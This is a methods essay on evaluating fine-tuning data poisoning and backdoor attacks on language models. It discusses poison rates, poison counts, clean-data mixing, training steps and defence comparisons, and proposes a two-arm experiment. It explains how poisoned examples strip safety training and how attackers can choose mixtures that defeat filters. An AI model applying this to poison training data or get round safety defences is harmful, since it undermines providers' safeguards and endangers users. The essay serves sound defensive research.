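When a customer controls all the training data but an experiment tests poison rates only up to 1 or 2 percent, the result probably understates what the customer could do if no one screened the data. If 100 harmful examples only partly remove a model's safety training, 5,000 might remove it completely. The understatement is smaller for a backdoor that already has enough poisoned examples to work. The experiment also overstates how hard it is to catch a careless customer, because a reader who struggles to find 100 bad examples among 5,000 would easily spot a file that contained only bad examples.

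A 10 percent poison rate overstates the share of pretraining data that a web contributor could control. Souly and colleagues trained their largest models on 260 billion tokens, so 10 percent would be 26 billion tokens, or about 15 million documents of the length they used. They cite an estimate that an attacker might manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia, which would be only about 0.27 percent of one common pretraining dataset. But 10 percent of a small fine-tuning set may be only 100 examples, which a web contributor could easily write. A test on such a set might therefore give a fair estimate of the risk from a backdoor that depends on the number of poisoned examples, but greatly overstate the risk from a general preference that clean data weakens.

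A defence tuned at one rate will usually look better than it is at other rates. Suppose a filter ranks 1,000 examples perfectly from most to least harmful, and its designers set it to delete the top tenth because their tests used 10 percent poison:

| Poisoned examples in the file | Poisoned examples left | Clean examples deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 90 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 400 | 0 |

At the poison rate used for tuning, the filter removes every poisoned example and no clean ones. At 50 percent, 400 of the 900 examples it keeps are poisoned, and at 1 percent it deletes 90 clean examples.

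The same problem can make a rival defence look worse than it is. Lu and colleagues ran Vaccine, Booster and another defence, Lisa, with their inventors' recommended settings, and Entesari and Fazlyab also copied settings from the original papers where they could. If those settings were chosen for a lower poison rate or shorter training, a rival might lose partly because nobody retuned it. A fair comparison would tune every defence with equal effort, on attacks that the final test doesn't use.

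Finally, researchers sometimes test a detector only on models trained entirely on poison, although attackers may mix theirs with ordinary data. This tends to make the detector look better than it is, since training on one narrow kind of data leaves a trace that ordinary data can hide. It can also make the detector look worse. In the German experiment of Clarke and colleagues, the students trained on 5,000 poisoned examples alone had no working backdoor, so a detector that correctly passed them would appear to have missed an attack.

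### A plan with two arms

Two sets of training runs would separate the effect of the poison rate from that of the poison count.

Arm one keeps the training set at 10,000 examples and tests poison rates of 0, 1, 5, 10, 30, 50, 90 and 100 percent, with three random seeds for each rate, for a total of 24 runs. The rates are closer together at the low end because results often change fastest there. Fendley and colleagues reproduce a curve in which one backdoor's success rose steeply between 1 and 5 percent and barely changed from 5 to 40 percent. The rates above 50 percent matter because few experiments have tried them, and because filters that look for a minority can flag the clean data, which is the minority at those rates.

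Arm two keeps the poison count at 100, 500 or 5,000 and adds 0, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 clean examples. Three seeds for each of the 12 combinations make 36 runs. The poison rates come out as follows:

| Poison count | No clean data | 1,000 clean | 10,000 clean | 100,000 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 100% | 33.3% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 83.3% | 33.3% | 4.8% |

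If only the number of poisoned examples matters, attack success should stay level across each row. If clean data weakens the attack, success should fall from left to right. If the attack needs clean data for contrast, success should rise. The rates of 33.3 and 4.8 percent each appear twice, the second time with ten times as many poisoned examples, so comparing the two results at each rate shows whether the number matters when the rate is fixed.

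Few experiments test both different poison rates in a dataset of fixed size and different amounts of clean data with a fixed amount of poison. Clarke and colleagues ran both tests, and they mention a 2026 study by Keshavs that ran only the first, poisoning 0.5 to 20 percent of 20,000 examples.

Three seeds are a minimum. They can show that results vary but are too few to measure the variation well, and chance had a large effect near the threshold in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiment. It makes sense to run extra seeds where neighbouring rates give very different results. Souly and colleagues ran extra repeats with GPT-3.5 Turbo at poison counts between 30 and 60. For the sets of 100,000, where each run cost more, they ran most counts only once.

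### Training steps

Every run in arm one has the same number of examples, so the same number of passes gives the same number of training steps. That isn't true of arm two:

steps = passes × examples / batch size

With batches of 32, one pass over 100 poisoned examples takes 4 steps, while one pass over the same examples plus 100,000 clean ones takes about 3,100. If the larger set produces a stronger backdoor, the extra steps could be the reason.

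Training on the 100 poisoned examples alone for 3,100 steps would take about 1,000 passes over them instead of one. The researcher can match the number of steps or the number of passes, but not both. A reasonable compromise is to use the same number of passes throughout, then add a control that trains on the poison alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took. With three counts and three seeds, this adds nine runs. Clarke and colleagues used such a control for their most diluted German mixture, but not for the intermediate ones.

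The learning rate also needs to follow the same schedule, scaled to the length of the run. When Souly and colleagues put the poison at the end of training, it worked well with a constant learning rate but much less well with one that fell towards zero. Shuffling the poisoned examples throughout the training set avoids this problem.

Researchers should also decide in advance whether to report the result at the end of training or the highest result during it. Clarke and colleagues use final figures in most of their experiments and each run's peak in some. A vendor can't choose when the buyer stops training, so the final figure is a fairer measure of a vendor's attack. A customer who can resubmit the file with a different number of training passes might get close to the peak.

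### Which clean data to add

The choice of clean data can decide whether an experiment finds anything. In the reward-hacking experiment of Clarke and colleagues, the best clean examples were the untrained model's own answers to tasks like those in the poisoned examples. The team then kept the poison rate at 20 percent and replaced those answers with four public datasets:

| Clean data | Misaligned answers under the grading prompt |
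|---|---|
| Answers to the same kind of task | 15.7% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 9.7% |
| CodeAlpaca (programming) | 8.8% |
| Open-Platypus (science and logic) | 7.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.0% |
| None | 6.7% |

A team that used GSM8K as its clean data would have concluded that clean data makes no difference. Arm two should therefore use clean data of the same kind as the poison, because an attacker who writes the whole set can supply it. Repeating the 10,000-clean-example column with unrelated clean data would take nine more runs and show how much the similarity between clean and poisoned data matters.

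Mixtures of the two kinds are also realistic. When the team replaced half of the clean number sequences in a German experiment with Alpaca prompts, the share of German answers fell from 33.6 percent to 28.4 or 10.4 percent, depending on where the Alpaca answers came from. A developer who adds general instructions to a suspicious dataset might therefore weaken a backdoor without removing it.

Clean data can also change a model. For example, harmless fine-tuning sometimes weakens refusals. Arm one has a control with no poison, but only at 10,000 examples. If clean training could cause the behaviour being tested, arm two needs its own control with 100,000 clean examples, which adds three runs.

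### Let the attacker choose last

An attacker who learns how a defence works will choose the mixture that suits them. An experiment can imitate this by fixing the defence and all its settings first, then searching for the mixture that does best against it. The score that matters is

worst case = the highest attack success rate over all mixtures the attacker can deliver

A defense's score depends on how much of the training file the attacker controls. One round of GradShield worked well at poison rates of 10 and 30 percent but did almost nothing at 90. It would score very well against an attacker who controls 30 percent of the file, but very badly against a customer who writes the whole file and can choose any rate. If the provider also rejects files with too many flagged examples, the experiment should test only mixtures that pass that check.

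Reporting the highest of several noisy results overstates the attack's success rate. If eight mixtures each have a true success rate of 20 percent, and each measurement has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the highest measurement will average about 34 percent. The researcher should retrain the highest-scoring mixture with new seeds and report the new results.

### Measure what the model can still do

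A low attack success rate may mean that a defence stopped the attack, or that it stopped the model from learning anything. Entesari and Fazlyab measured both. They fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-4B on school mathematics with half of the data poisoned, and compared their own method with two others that looked about as safe:

| Defence | Harmful answers | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 63.3% |
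| SafeLoRA | 35.8% | 13.5% |
| AsFT | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| Their method | 36.0% | 26.7% |
| Model before the poisoned fine-tuning | 35.0% | 17.0% |

With SafeLoRA and AsFT, the models solved fewer problems than before the customer's training began. On harmful answers alone, AsFT would have won.

Attack experiments need the same check, with a clean-trained model for comparison. Souly and colleagues tested a Llama model on 100 easy science questions before and after fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. Its accuracy fell from 95 to 75 percent. A model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without any poison scored only 50 percent, so much of the loss seems to have come from the fine-tuning itself. This seems to be partly because the training data contained no multiple-choice questions and the models had trouble replying with a letter.

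Backdoor tests should also include prompts without the trigger and prompts with something similar to it. If the trigger is a specific name but the model misbehaves on any unfamiliar name, it has learned a broader rule than the attacker intended, and ordinary users may activate the backdoor by accident.

### What to report

Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of post-training attacks often gave the poison rate without the count. Fendley and colleagues recorded 34 traits for each of the papers they reviewed, which is more than most authors would list. Six would let a reader judge whether the rate suits the attacker. The last column fills them in for the highest rate in the customer experiment of Bowen and colleagues:

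| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share | The fraction of the data that the attacker could have written, at each training stage | 100% of the fine-tuning file |
| Rate | Poisoned examples divided by all examples, and the same in tokens | 2% of examples |
| Count | The number of different poisoned examples | 100 |
| Source of clean data | Who chose it, and how closely it resembles the poison | Book passages, chosen by the attacker and unlike the poison |
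| Training length | Passes, batch size and total steps, with the learning rate | 5 passes in batches of 4, or 6,250 steps |
| Screening assumed | What checks the data must pass, and whether the experiment ran them | A moderation filter, which only the GPT models had |

The rate needs a stated denominator because some teams measure the poison against the clean data alone. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) sets a budget of poisoned tokens as a fraction b of the clean tokens, then converts it:

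poison rate = b / (1 + b)

The difference hardly matters for small amounts of poison. Adding poison equal to 1 percent of the clean data gives a rate of 0.99 percent. But adding as much poison as there is clean data gives a rate of 50 percent, which a careless reader could mistake for 100 percent.

### If sixty runs are too many

The two arms need 60 runs before any extra controls, and a study that compares five defences would need 300. Sixty runs isn't unusual for small models. Pallakonda and colleagues trained 161 models to map one backdoor, and *PoisonForge* covers more than 200 configurations. The number of runs is a serious objection for a large model or a fine-tuning service that charges by the token.

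One pass over the data for all 60 runs covers about 1.3 million training examples. At the speed of Bowen and colleagues, whose runs took three to nine hours for five passes over 5,000 examples, the plan would take one to three weeks on one machine. Longer examples or more passes would add to that. A team could cut the number of training examples by 70 percent and still keep 51 of the 60 runs by dropping the column with 100,000 clean examples.

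The smallest subset that still separates rate from count has five conditions:

- 10,000 clean examples
- 500 poisoned and 9,500 clean
- 5,000 poisoned and 5,000 clean
- 10,000 poisoned
- 500 poisoned alone, trained for as many steps as the others

Running each of the five conditions with three seeds makes 15 runs, which use about 11 percent of the full experiment's compute. The first four conditions are a coarse version of arm one. Comparing the second with the fifth shows how clean data changes the effect of the same 500 poisoned examples, and comparing the fourth with the fifth shows whether a larger variety of poisoned examples strengthens the attack when there is no clean data. If the learning rate is constant, saving a copy of the fifth model after its first pass also shows the poison's effect when the model has seen each example only once.

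This subset could miss an attack that needs a few thousand poisoned examples and a low poison rate. The full plan would catch such an attack with its mix of 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples. The subset would also locate any peak only roughly.

Defence studies can save more runs by testing the full range of poison rates on only one small model. Entesari and Fazlyab tested four rates on their 4-billion-parameter model and only the 50 percent rate on the two larger ones. For a defence against customers, testing 90 percent on every model would be a better use of the next few runs than filling in the rates below 50 percent, because a customer can poison that much of the data and most of the defences Entesari and Fazlyab compared have never been tested at that rate.
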